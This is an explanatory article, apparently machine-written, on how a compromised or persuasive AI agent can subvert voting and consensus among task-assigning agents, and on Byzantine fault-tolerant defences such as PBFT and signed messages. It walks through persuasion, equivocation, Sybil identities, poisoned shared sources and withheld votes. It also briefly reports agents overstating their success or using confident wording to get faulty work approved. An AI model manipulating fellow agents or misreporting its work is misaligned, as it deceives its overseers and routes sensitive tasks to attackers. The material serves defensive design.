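# Attacks on voting and consensus among AI agents that assign tasks

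## How AI agents assign tasks by vote, and what compromising one changes

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting with its tools and checking the outcome. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define agents by this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and expect them to interact increasingly, both within and between organisations. Agents that work as a group need some method of task assignment, which means deciding which agent, robot or process does each job. One coordinating program can make that decision, or the group can make it by voting or by passing proposals around until every member accepts the same one.

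When agents vote, no single mistaken agent decides the outcome. Voting can also limit sabotage, since an attacker who takes over one of three voters gets only one of the three votes. How much protection it gives depends on what else the attacker can do from inside the group. Voters often talk before they vote, they may read the same documents, and their votes travel over a network where messages can arrive late or never.

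### Three voters and one sensitive job

Suppose AI agents A, B and C vote on whether worker X or worker Y gets a job that involves a company's payroll records. The workers may be AI agents too. Each voter casts one vote based on the information it has about the two workers, and the worker with at least two votes gets the job. X is the right choice, but an attacker wants the job to go to Y, perhaps because the attacker controls Y and wants the records.

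A quorum is the number of votes that the protocol (the rules for exchanging messages and counting votes) requires before the agents can act. In this example it is two out of three, a bare majority. The company could instead require all three votes before anyone touches the payroll. The compromised agent, A, could then no longer push Y through with the help of one other agent, but it could block X forever by withholding its vote.

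An honest agent follows the protocol. It votes for the worker it judges better and sends the same vote to everyone. It can still misjudge the workers, because "honest" describes only its conduct. When an agent is compromised, the attacker chooses its messages and votes. Those votes are counted the same way whether the attacker used stolen credentials or an instruction hidden in a document. An insider is a compromised agent that acts only through the rights of an ordinary group member, with no access to the network or the vote counter.

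An influenced agent is an honest agent whose vote changes because of what the attacker says, hides or delays. If A talks B into voting for Y, B has broken no rule, and its log will show a properly formed vote with a reason attached. This is much of what makes a vote hard to defend, because checks for rule-breaking will find nothing wrong with B.

Engineers who design systems of many computers classify failures by severity. In a crash fault, a participant stops sending messages but never sends a false one. A Byzantine fault is arbitrary misbehaviour, which can include telling different participants different things. A compromised agent counts as Byzantine because the attacker can make it do anything, including behave correctly until a decisive vote. A protocol is Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps its guarantees when up to a stated number f of its n participants are Byzantine. With some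 kinds of messaging, three participants are too few to tolerate even one Byzantine participant.

Two of those guarantees are agreement and validity. Agreement means that all honest agents reach the same decision. Validity requires the decision to depend on what the honest agents propose, for example by making any value they all propose win. Neither ensures that the decision is good. If A persuades B and C to propose Y before the vote, a protocol that satisfies both guarantees will still assign the payroll to Y.

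### What one compromised vote costs

Suppose each of the three agents, when honest, picks the right worker with probability p = 0.8, independently of the others. The group is right when all three are right, which has probability p³ = 0.512, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) = 0.384. The total is 3p² − 2p³ = 0.896, so voting cuts the chance of a wrong assignment from 20% for a single agent to about 10%.

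If the attacker compromises A and makes it always vote for Y, X wins only when B and C are both right, which has probability p² = 0.64. The chance of a wrong assignment rises from 0.104 to 0.36, roughly three and a half times as high. If the company knew that B was honest, it would do better to drop the vote and ask B alone. But it doesn't know that, and picking one of the three agents at random would give the right answer with probability ⅔ × 0.8, about 0.53, so voting is still better than picking at random.

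If A voted by coin toss, it would do much less harm than if it were hostile. The group would be right whenever B and C were both right, and half the time when they disagreed. Its probability of being right would be p² + p(1 − p) = p, or 0.8.

If A crashes and two votes are still required, B and C both pick X with probability 0.64, as before. They both pick Y with probability 0.04, and with probability 0.32 they split and nobody gets the job. A compromised A turns every split into a win for Y, so its vote changes the outcome only when the honest agents disagree.

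Now suppose that A, besides voting, can talk to B and flip B's vote half of the time when B would otherwise have voted correctly. B then votes for X with probability 0.4, C still does so with probability 0.8, and X wins with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The attacker, which controls one of the three votes, therefore gets its way in 68% of the assignments.

| Situation | X gets the job (right) | Y gets the job (wrong) | No decision |
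|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest agents, two votes decide | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0 |
| A has crashed, two votes decide | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| A always votes for Y, two votes decide | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A votes for Y and flips half of B's correct votes | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| A always votes for Y, all three votes required | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The bottom row shows that the stricter quorum makes wrong assignments rare, but also makes it rare for a task to be assigned at all. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for payroll access, provided that somebody notices the deadlock and steps in. If the system instead responds to a deadlock by giving the task to a default worker, the attacker has a reason to find out which worker that is.

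Let q be the probability that A flips a correct vote by B. The group then assigns the task correctly with probability p²(1 − q). With p = 0.8, this drops below one half once q passes about 0.22, or roughly one success in five tries. If A can also influence C, and flips each correct vote independently with probability 0.5, the chance of a correct assignment falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Adding voters reduces the harm a compromised agent can do with its vote alone. With five agents and three votes needed, the group is right with probability 0.942 when everyone is honest and 0.819 when one agent always votes wrong. The compromised agent removes most of the benefit of voting, but the group still does slightly better than a single honest agent. With seven agents, one of them compromised, the probability is 0.901, slightly better than with three honest agents. These figures assume that the compromised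 agent does not influence the other agents. If it can message the whole group at once, its influence does not shrink in proportion as the group grows.

The probabilities 0.8 and one half are round numbers chosen to illustrate the mechanism, not experimental results. The example also assumes that the agents make errors independently, which can make voting look more accurate than it is. Agents that share a base model or a source of information tend to be wrong on the same cases, which is called correlated failure. If A, B and C always erred on the same cases, three honest votes would be right with probability 0.8, the same as one honest vote.

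### From one vote to a deciding position

Persuasion is only one of the ways in which an attacker with a minority of the votes can end up deciding the result:

- A persuades another agent in the discussion before the vote, so that an honest vote goes to Y.
- A equivocates, which means that it sends conflicting votes in the same round: it tells B that it backs X and tells C that it backs Y, and if B and C disagree, each of them counts two votes for its own favourite.
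- The attacker delays or suppresses an honest vote until the deadline has passed, and the group decides without it.
- The attacker plants false evidence in a source that all the voters consult, and every vote shifts at once.
- The attacker controls the coordinator that puts the question, or the tally that counts the answers, or registers several identities and votes under each of them.

These attacks need different kinds of access. For persuasion, A needs only its ordinary right to speak. Reid and colleagues give a reason to expect persuasion to work on language models. They describe a "conformity bias", in which models trained to be agreeable move towards an apparent consensus when they ought to be checking for themselves. They warn that a discussion over several rounds can end in a false consensus, with the agents reinforcing one another's wrong conclusion. Instead of arguing the merits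 of X and Y, an attacker might only need A to give B the impression that C has already been persuaded.

An attacker can plant evidence without compromising any voter. If the attacker writes false information to the shared document or database, all three agents read it and vote for Y. To an observer who takes unanimity as a sign of quality, that result looks better than an honest two-to-one vote. The problem is worse when agents share a base model, a training history or a prompt, and therefore have the same blind spots, a condition Reid and colleagues call "model monoculture". A forged record that fools one of these agents will probably fool the rest.

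In a Sybil attack, one party votes under several identities, so three votes may not come from three parties. If the quorum is fixed at two, A needs only one extra identity to assign the job without any honest agent. How easily A can get one depends on who issues identities. An organisation that runs every agent can keep a list of voters. Reid and colleagues contrast this with open environments, where agents from unknown parties meet on public infrastructure and nobody has the standing to issue identities to all of them. They also note that an agent there can misbehave and return under a new name. In such an environment, the number of voters is a poor guide to the number of parties.

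An attacker who controls the tally can announce any result, regardless of how the agents voted. The coordinator decides which workers appear on the ballot, which voters are asked and when voting closes, so an attacker who compromises it can often get the result it wants more subtly, even when every voter is honest.

### How security catalogues describe the threat

OWASP, a non-profit known mainly for its lists of weaknesses in web applications, has also published several catalogues of threats to AI agents. Draft version 0.5 of AIVSS, its scheme for scoring the severity of weaknesses in AI agents, comes close to naming the attack on a vote. The fourth of its ten core risks concerns how agents coordinate and includes "Quorum Manipulation", in which attackers hijack multiple agents in a cluster or group and can then manipulate the group as a whole.

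Applied to the payroll example, that definition describes an attacker who has taken over both A and B and so has enough votes to win. It doesn't cover the easier attack, in which one agent is compromised and the other is influenced. A neighbouring entry, "Rogue Autonomy", comes closer because it covers a single misaligned agent that influences others to work against the intended goals, but it doesn't mention votes. None of the seven example scenarios OWASP gives for the whole category involves a vote. They include forged market signals that mislead trading agents and a malicious agent that someone has registered in a company directory, disguised as a data-checking service.

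The list of key risks in version 0.8 no longer includes the entry, but OWASP kept "Rogue Autonomy", "Shared Knowledge Poisoning" (corrupting information that several agents rely on) and "Coordination Protocol Manipulation" (subverting the logic that directs the agents, for instance to inject unauthorised tasks). For someone defending a vote, the loss is smaller than it sounds, because the remaining entries describe ways to gain control of a group, while the old one described little more than already having it. Still, nothing in the new list would prompt an engineer to ask how many votes one compromised agent is effectively worth.

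OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies an existing OWASP taxonomy of AI agent threats to systems in which several agents coordinate. The taxonomy has fifteen core threats, which a playbook based on the guide reproduces in its chapter *Threat Taxonomy*. None of them is specific to voting, so an attack on the payroll vote would probably be classified as agent communication poisoning, rogue agents or identity spoofing, depending on how it was carried out.

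In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the guide with research on multi-agent security and proposed seventeen further classes of threat. They judged that the guide misses ten of these entirely and covers seven in part. None of the seventeen is devoted to votes or quorums either, but several describe what an influenced agent looks like in practice. In "affective prompt framing", one agent sways another through tone or a show of authority. In their example, an agent's confident wording leads a second agent, whose job is to check the work, to approve a faulty result. In "trust misuse between legitimate agents", an uncompromised agent overstates its own success so that the checker won't undo its work.

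That second class complicates the division of agents into honest and compromised. An agent may mislead the others without any attacker involved, because its training or instructions reward it for looking successful. Under the definitions above, it still counts as honest if it follows the protocol, and a protocol that only requires well-formed messages will not exclude it. In the vote, the effect on B is the same as if A had been hostile.

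These documents describe scenarios and don't measure how often one compromised agent swings a vote. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt openly present multi-agent security as an anticipatory discipline, meant to identify what is possible without waiting for incidents. The playbook's *Case Studies* chapter likewise describes its three cases as plausible threats and "not accounts of specific security incidents at named organizations". Scenarios are useful for designing a system, but a company can't use them to determine whether its own three agents have a q of 0.05 or 0.5. In the arithmetic above, that difference lowers the chance of a right assignment from 0.61 to 0.32.

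Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest ways to measure such things. One is to inject faults, by delaying or corrupting messages between agents, and see whether the system still does its job. Another is to turn certain agents into attackers that spread false content and track how far it travels through networks of different shapes. They also point to a hidden-role game, devised by Curvo, in which some agents are secretly traitors. Its score measures how consistently the traitors vote as a bloc, but not how many honest players they win over.

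### Reported incidents

A catalogue based on real attacks would be better evidence of what attackers have done. In December 2025, OWASP announced its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it described as "grounded in real-world attacks" (OWASP, 2025). The ten categories, as listed in VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, include insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, but not voting or consensus. That omission is weak evidence that such attacks have been rare, because an analyst could easily have filed one under any of those three categories.

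OWASP's AIVSS draft also cites a real event in its references on tool misuse, a December 2025 press report that Google's AI coding platform had deleted an entire drive. That was an accident with a destructive tool, and no group of agents had voted on it. Neither this accident nor the invented scenarios establish whether anyone has attacked a vote by which deployed AI agents assign their tasks. A successful attack by persuasion would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the records would contain three valid votes, two of them for Y, and at least one of those two would be from an agent that had followed every rule.

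## Three generals: why one liar can defeat two honest parties

Suppose agent A equivocates in the payroll vote, telling B that it backs worker X and telling C that it backs worker Y. B and C can find the mismatch by comparing what they heard, but B knows what A told C only from C's report, so B can't tell whether A lied to one of them or C is lying now. If the messages are unsigned, no procedure for three agents can guarantee that the two honest ones reach the same decision.

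Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved this in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. They were thinking more of broken hardware than of attackers. Several processors doing the same job may need to agree on the time or on a sensor reading, but a faulty processor may report different values to different neighbours. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalled that engineers had generally assumed three processors could cope if one of them was faulty.

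*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story. Generals surrounding a city can communicate only by messenger and must all follow the same plan, although some may be traitors. Lamport wrote in a note on the paper that it was published mainly to give the problem its new name. He had noticed how much attention a good story could win for a less important problem.

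### One order, two recipients

In the army version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. Here the commander is a coordinator, A, which names the worker for the payroll job, and B and C are the recipients that have to act on the order. The procedure must satisfy agreement and validity, whichever one of the three agents is compromised. For a single order, these conditions become:

- Agreement: all honest recipients act on the same order.
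- Validity: if the coordinator is honest, every honest recipient acts on the order it sent.

A vote needs the same guarantees. An agent that announces its vote acts as the coordinator for that message, and the others have to agree on what it said. If the guarantees hold for every vote, all the honest agents have the same list of votes, and applying the same counting rule gives them the same winner.

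With three agents, there are three situations to compare. In each, A sends its order, and then B and C tell each other what A said.

| Compromised agent | A's order to B | A's order to C | B tells C that A said | C tells B that A said | What the conditions demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | X | X | X | Y | B must choose X |
| A | X | Y | X | Y | B and C must choose the same worker |
| B | Y | Y | X | Y | C must choose Y |

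B receives the same messages whether A or C is compromised. A sends B the order X, and C reports that A said Y. If C is the liar, B must choose X, because A is an honest coordinator and its order was X. B can't tell the two situations apart, so it must also choose X when A is the liar.

C has the same difficulty. Whether A or B is compromised, C receives Y from A and a report of X from B. It must choose Y when B is the liar, so it must also choose Y when A is. But then a lying A gets B to choose X and C to choose Y, which violates agreement. Written as a chain, the contradiction is:

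X = B's choice when C lies = B's choice when A lies = C's choice when A lies = C's choice when B lies = Y

The outer links follow from validity and the middle one from agreement. The remaining two hold because an agent that receives the same messages acts the same way.

B could refuse to assign the job whenever the reports conflict. A compromised C could then cancel any order from an honest coordinator with one false report, so that rule violates validity. More rounds of messages don't help either, because the liar can keep its story consistent. Lamport and colleagues give roughly this informal argument but warn readers to be "very suspicious" of it, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results.

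They refer to the 1980 paper for the rigorous version. In it, Pease and colleagues describe an exchange by assigning a value to every possible chain of reports, such as what C told B that A had told C. They then construct the three situations chain by chain, so that each honest recipient sees the same messages in the two situations it would need to distinguish. Because the chains can be any length, the proof covers procedures with any number of rounds.

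### From three agents to 3f + 1

In general, n agents using unsigned messages can tolerate f compromised ones only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one compromised agent requires at least four agents in total, tolerating two requires seven, and tolerating three requires ten. A group of six can therefore tolerate only one, the same as a group of four.

Lamport and colleagues derive the bound from the three-agent case. Suppose a procedure let six agents tolerate two liars. Three agents could then run it by each simulating two of the six. If one of the three were compromised, at most two simulated agents would be, which the procedure could tolerate. The three real agents could then copy the decisions of their simulated agents and reach agreement despite a liar, which is impossible. The same construction works for any group of 3f or fewer agents with f liars, with each real agent simulating at most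 f agents.

Lamport and colleagues showed that three generals with one traitor among them can't reach even approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another. If they could, they could also solve the original problem. The commander would send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time close to either hour would know the order, and one who settled on a time in between would ask the other lieutenant what he had decided. The result also applies to agents that negotiate a start time or a price for a job, if they use unsigned messages and must stay as close to an honest coordinator's figure as to one another's.

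### Four agents and unsigned messages

With a fourth agent, D, a short procedure works. The coordinator A sends its order to B, C and D. Each recipient then relays what it received to the other two. Every recipient has three values, one directly from A and two relayed, and takes the majority. If a message doesn't arrive, or there is no majority, the recipient uses a default that everyone fixed in advance, such as "assign nobody".

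Suppose A is compromised and sends X to B, but Y to C and D. The recipients are honest, so each tells the other two what it received. The upper three rows of the table show the result. The lower two rows show what happens if A is honest and orders X, but D is compromised and claims to have received Y.

| Liar | Recipient | From A | Relayed by B | Relayed by C | Relayed by D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
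| A | B | X | | Y | Y | Y |
| A | C | Y | X | | Y | Y |
| A | D | Y | X | Y | | Y |
| D | B | X | | X | Y | X |
| D | C | X | X | | Y | X |

If the coordinator, A, is the group's one liar, the recipients all relay truthfully and end up with the same three values, whatever A sent. If A had sent X to B, Y to C and nothing to D, all three would have held X, Y and the default, found no majority, and assigned nobody. When a recipient lies instead, each honest recipient has the true order from A and a second copy from the other honest recipient, which together outvote the lie. In a group of three, there is no other honest recipient to send that second copy.

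In the upper half of the table, the group has unanimously given the payroll job to Y, the attacker's choice. When the coordinator is compromised, the procedure guarantees only that B and C will not act on different orders.

To hold a vote, each of the four agents takes a turn as coordinator and sends its vote through the procedure. Each turn takes nine messages (three orders and six relays), so the whole vote takes 36. The number of messages rises quickly with the number of liars. To tolerate f liars, the general procedure needs f + 1 rounds, because each recipient must relay what it heard by acting as coordinator in a smaller version of the same procedure. With seven agents and two liars, delivering one order takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages, and a vote takes 1,092.

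Lamport and colleagues assume that the network delivers every message correctly and that the receiver knows who sent each message and can detect when one is missing. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy when an attacker can delay messages.

### Signed messages

The impossibility proof depends on C being able to misreport what A said, which digital signatures prevent. A digital signature is data attached to a message that only the signer can produce and anyone can check, and it no longer matches if someone alters the message. A compromised agent can still sign any message with its own key.

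The signed procedure works with three agents. A signs its order and sends it to B and C, and each forwards the signed order it received to the other. If a recipient has seen exactly one distinct order with A's valid signature, it follows that order. If it has seen several or none, it applies a fixed rule shared by all agents, such as "assign nobody".

Suppose A sends B a signed order for X and sends C a signed order for Y. After B and C forward these orders to each other, each has both. They apply the same rule to the same set, so neither assigns the job. They also know that A is compromised, because only A could have produced the two signatures. They couldn't learn this in the unsigned case, because each had to consider that the other might be lying. They can show the two signed orders to the company as proof.

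If A is honest and sends B and C a signed order for X, a compromised C can no longer convince B that A ordered Y, because C can't forge A's signature. C can stay silent, but B already has the signed order for X and follows it.

Lamport and colleagues extend the procedure to any number of compromised agents, which requires more rounds of forwarding. The forwarding is essential. If B acts on the signed order for X without waiting to hear from C, B will see a valid signature and no sign that anything is wrong. A signature also doesn't make A's order a good one. If A signs Y for both recipients, both will follow that order.

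How strong the signatures must be depends on the threat. Lamport points out in his note on the 1980 paper that, against random hardware failure, a signature only has to be something a broken processor is very unlikely to produce by accident, which is easy to arrange. Against an attacker who has taken over an AI agent, the signatures must be cryptographically secure, and the attacker must not be able to obtain the other agents' keys.

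### Quorum overlap

The signed procedure requires B and C to know when they have waited long enough for forwarded orders, which they can't know on a network where messages can be arbitrarily late. Protocols for such networks let an agent act as soon as it has seen a quorum of matching votes, and rely on the quorums being large enough to overlap.

Two quorums of q members each must share at least 2q − n members, because their sizes add up to 2q and there are only n members in total. An honest member never votes for two conflicting results in the same round, so X and Y can't both get a quorum if the overlap always contains an honest member. They can both get one if the overlap may contain only the liar, who can vote for both.

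With three agents and a quorum of two, two quorums can share just one agent. For example, A and B can form a quorum for X while A and C form one for Y. With four agents and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two agents, so if one agent is compromised, at least one of the shared agents is honest.

| Members | Quorum | Smallest possible overlap | Honest members guaranteed in the overlap, with one liar | Can the group decide if the liar stays silent? |
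|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | yes |

Adding a fifth agent makes the vote less secure if the company goes back to a bare majority, because two bare majorities in an odd-sized group may overlap in just one agent. Signatures don't fix this, since A can sign a vote for X to show B and a vote for Y to show C. The directory vote of Tor, an anonymity network, had this kind of weakness, which let one authority produce a second valid result.

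The 3f + 1 bound follows from the same arithmetic. To guarantee an honest member in every overlap, 2q − n must be at least f + 1. To let the group decide when all f compromised members stay silent, q can be at most n − f. Substituting this largest allowed value, q = n − f, into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (PBFT; Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a usable system built on this overlap. The protocol keeps identical copies of a service, called replicas, on 3f + 1 computers. All replicas must carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the others, the backups, check it. A view is the period during which one replica serves as primary.

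Suppose there are four replicas, A, B, C and D, with A as primary. Two requests are waiting, one to give the payroll job to X and one to give it to Y, and whichever the replicas execute first takes effect. A request goes through these steps:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number, say 17, and announces this to the backups. A backup refuses the announcement if it has already accepted a different request as number 17 in the same view.
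2. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts tells all the other replicas so. A replica regards the request as prepared when it holds the primary's announcement and 2f matching messages from different backups, possibly including its own. With four replicas, that means the primary and two backups.
3. **Commit.** Each replica for which the request is prepared announces this to the others. When a replica has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, here three, it executes the request, provided it has executed all the earlier ones.
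4. **Reply.** The replicas send the result to the client that made the request. The client accepts it after f + 1 matching replies, here two, because at least one of them must come from an honest replica.

Suppose A equivocates by telling B that number 17 is the request for X and telling C and D that it is the request for Y. B sends a prepare message for X, but needs a matching one from C or D. Both are honest and have already accepted Y, so X can't become prepared. Y can become prepared with A's announcement and the messages from C and D. If there were only three replicas and two were enough to prepare a request, A and B could prepare X while A and C prepared Y.

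Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains that the pre-prepare phase exists because the primary may lie. An earlier protocol from her group was designed only for crashes, so the replicas trusted the primary to assign the order. PBFT adds a phase in which the replicas check that they received the same assignment.

The commit phase protects decisions when the primary changes. If requests stall, the backups time out and move to a new view with the next replica as primary. The new primary must collect messages from 2f + 1 replicas, including itself, listing the requests they had prepared. A request that any honest replica has executed must have been prepared by at least f + 1 honest replicas. Those f + 1 replicas and the 2f + 1 that sent messages add up to one more than the total of 3f + 1, so at least one honest replica is in both groups and its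 message lists the request. The backups repeat the new primary's calculation, so it can't omit the request undetected.

A single compromised backup can't force a change of primary, because that takes f + 1 replicas. A compromised primary can provoke one by stalling, but the role rotates, so compromised replicas can hold it for at most f views in a row. Late messages can delay PBFT, but they don't make honest replicas execute requests in different orders. In a file-system test, Castro and Liskov found PBFT only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated system, though the library they tested didn't yet implement the change of primary.

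All of this assumes that no more than f replicas are compromised at once. Castro and Liskov therefore want replicas to fail independently, and recommend that each run different code on a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. Four agents that share one model and one prompt are far less independent than replicas set up this way.

### When three voters are enough

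Both 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 appear in the literature as the number of members needed to withstand f bad ones, and it is easy to use the smaller number where the larger is needed. The smaller number is right when each voter sends one vote to a counter that everyone trusts, and the counter announces one result. A then cannot tell different members different things. If the honest voters all give the same answer, they need only outnumber the liars, so two honest votes out of three are enough.

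Without a trusted tally, the voters also have to agree on what the votes were, which requires the extra members unless something else restricts the liar.

| Who counts, and what the members and the network can do | Members needed | For f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted tally, honest voters all give the same answer | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| No tally, members may crash but never lie | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| No tally, members may lie, unsigned messages arrive on time | 3f + 1 | 4 |
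| No tally, members may lie, signed messages arrive on time | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| No tally, members may lie, signed messages may be arbitrarily late | 3f + 1 | 4 |

When agents can crash but not lie, Liskov uses quorums of f + 1, and it is enough for two quorums to share one member because that member never lies. In the fourth row, signatures alone would let any number of honest agents agree on a single order. The 2f + 1 figure, which Lamport's note also gives, keeps honest agents in the majority when they count the votes.

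PBFT needs 3f + 1 replicas to agree on the order of requests when up to f of them are faulty, but a client needs only f + 1 matching replies because it counts them itself. A company whose three agents report to a secure server it controls is like that client. If the agents instead message one another and each starts work when it sees two votes, they need either a fourth agent or signatures and a dependable deadline.

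### Agreement on the wrong worker

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They didn't define a bad plan, but proposed a majority vote, reasoning that a few traitors can change its result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That reasoning may be fair for generals choosing between two reasonable plans, but it fails in the payroll vote because Y is the wrong worker even if B and C disagree about it.

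The usual validity conditions don't determine the result when B votes for X and C votes for Y. *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (2016), a survey, lists the familiar rule that if all honest members propose the same value, the result must be that value. It also lists a stricter rule, that the result must be a value some honest member proposed. Either X or Y would satisfy both rules here.

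*Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter condition, voting validity, which requires the result to be the option with the most votes among the honest members. In the paper's example, three of ten members are compromised, which satisfies the 3f + 1 bound. Three honest members vote for option 0, two for option 1, and one each for options 2 and 3. Option 0 should win, but if the three liars all vote for option 1, option 1 wins by five votes to three, and no one has equivocated or broken a rule that the others could check.

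A smaller example shows why no better protocol can fix this. Suppose four agents cast two votes for X and two for Y, and one of the four is compromised. If the compromised agent voted for Y, the honest agents preferred X by two to one, and if it voted for X, they preferred Y by two to one. The votes look the same in both cases, so no counting rule can return the honest preference in both.

Xu and colleagues show that voting validity can be guaranteed only if the honest members' favourite leads the runner-up by more than f votes, since the liars can close any smaller gap by backing the runner-up. If B is the number of honest votes for the runner-up and C the number for all lower options together, their protocol needs n > 2f + 2B + C as well as n > 3f. In the ten-member example, 2f + 2B + C is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12, which is more than n. If the honest votes had been five, one and one, the sum would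 have been 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, and the protocol would have returned the right winner.

For the four-agent payroll vote, we again assume that each honest agent picks X with probability 0.8. A always votes for Y, and an agent needs three votes to get the job. X wins only if all three honest agents choose it, which has probability 0.512. Y wins if at least two of them choose it, which has probability 0.104. In the remaining 38% of cases, nobody gets the job. Y won 36% of the time with three agents and a trusted tally, so adding the fourth agent and requiring a larger quorum cuts wrong assignments by more than two thirds but leaves more than a third of votes undecided.

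All the remaining wrong assignments satisfy voting validity. In each of them, at least two of the three honest agents voted for Y, so the protocol correctly reported a mistaken majority. In *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, by Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), members submit full rankings of the candidates, and the result must satisfy a condition called Pareto-validity. This condition also depends on what the honest members prefer, whether or not they are right.

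Xu and colleagues offer a more cautious variant for safety-critical uses. An agent supports an option only if it leads by more than f votes in the count that the agent sees, because the liars could have created any smaller lead. If the protocol produces a result, that result is always the honest favourite, but the protocol is certain to finish only when the honest lead exceeds 2f. For other cases, they suggest voting again after the honest members have reconsidered.

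That suggestion is safe only if, as they also assume, honest members form their preferences independently and nobody lobbies them. If A can talk to B between rounds, each repeated vote gives A another chance to change B's mind, and B's new vote then counts as an honest preference for Y.

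## Three agents and a deadline: withheld and late votes

A compromised agent can change a group's decision without arguing for anything or making a false statement, by leaving something out of a message. An attacker can also change the decision by delaying an honest agent's message. The other agents will have trouble telling either attack from an ordinary fault.

### An omitted proposal

Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations*, give an example with three agents. These agents are selfish rather than hostile: each wants the group to agree, but preferably on its own proposal. They use a textbook protocol designed for crash faults. In each of two fixed rounds, every agent sends the others all the proposals it has received so far, and after the second round it picks the smallest. Agent 1 proposes the value 1, agent 2 proposes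 2 and agent 3 proposes 3, so 1 should normally win. Agent 2 can sometimes prevent that:

1. In round 1, agent 1 sends its proposal to agent 2 and crashes before sending it to agent 3. Agent 2 now has all three values, while agent 3 has only 2 and 3.
2. In round 2, agent 2 should pass on all three values, but it leaves out the 1.
3. At the end of round 2, agent 2 has heard nothing more from agent 1, and agent 3's message doesn't mention the 1. Agent 2 can infer that agent 1 crashed before its proposal reached agent 3.
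4. Agent 2 chooses 2. Agent 3 has seen only 2 and 3, so it also chooses 2.

Agent 3 cannot tell this from a run in which agent 1 crashed before sending anything. If agent 2 had heard from agent 1 in round 2, or seen the 1 in agent 3's message, it would have chosen 1 as the protocol requires. The trick therefore never endangers agreement as long as only one agent tries it. But if agent 3 also prefers 2 to 1 and uses the same trick, agent 1 can crash in round 2 after reaching agent 2 but not agent 3. Agent 2 then chooses 1 while agent 3 chooses 2.

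This could happen at a company that settles competing proposals with a priority list of workers, such as X before Y before Z. Suppose B proposes X but crashes halfway through sending the proposal, the compromised A suppresses X, and C accepts Y.

An agent can catch some omissions. If agent 1 is still running in round 2, its message to agent 3 shows that agent 2's report left something out. But agent 2 can avoid this by sending nothing in round 2, as though it had crashed too, and no other agent can prove that it hasn't.

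### The remedy and its assumptions

In the protocol that Bei and colleagues propose, agents exchange their proposals and records of which messages arrived. Each agent marks every message as sent, not sent, still uncertain or impossible to ever know about. It then looks for a pattern of crashes that would explain everything it has received, and simulates the protocol under that pattern. If the simulation doesn't match what the agent received, the agent chooses a special value that nobody proposed, which punishes the cheat by ruining the agreement for everyone.

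The group adopts the preferred value of a single agent, which the paper calls the dictator. Agent 1 is the first dictator. If it crashes before everyone receives its value, the role passes to the lowest-numbered agent that missed its message. This gives agents less reason to pretend that they received the message. To deter fake crashes, the dictator sends its value in two parts over consecutive rounds, and agents stop sending messages to any agent that has gone silent. An agent that fakes a crash may therefore miss the second part and be unable to decide.

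This protocol resists two colluding agents. A version that attaches random numbers to messages resists, with high probability, any number of colluders short of the whole group. But if colluders can confer privately between rounds and even one agent might crash, no protocol can resist even two colluders.

The remedy depends on three assumptions that a company may not be able to make. The first is that rounds are fixed, so no agent can wait to read the others' messages before sending its own for that round. The second is that honest agents may crash but never behave arbitrarily. The third is that cheats never risk breaking the agreement, because they regard that as a disaster. This last assumption fits a selfish business partner better than an attacker, who may be happy for the payroll job to go unassigned.

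The dictator is also a problem, because if A happens to be agent 1, Y wins without any manipulation. Bei and colleagues use a classic voting theorem to show that a dictator is unavoidable in their setting. With three or more options, the only rule that never rewards a voter for misstating its preference is to follow one fixed voter. The theorem doesn't cover a choice between two workers, where a majority vote gives no voter a reason to misstate its preference.

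### Why a late vote looks like a missing one

In fixed rounds, an agent that hears nothing by the end of the round knows that something has failed. If there is no limit on how long a message can take, B can't tell whether a silent C has crashed or its vote is about to arrive, because B has received the same messages in both cases. A rule that B must wait for C's vote will make it wait forever if C has crashed, while a rule that lets B go ahead will sometimes leave out a vote that was on its way.

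Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no better rule can remove this difficulty. They assume that the network eventually delivers every message correctly and exactly once, that no process lies, and that at most one process stops. Messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, processes can run arbitrarily slowly, and there are no synchronised clocks, so protocols cannot use time-outs. Under these conditions, every deterministic protocol that can reach either of two decisions, but never both in the same run, has some possible run in which it never decides.

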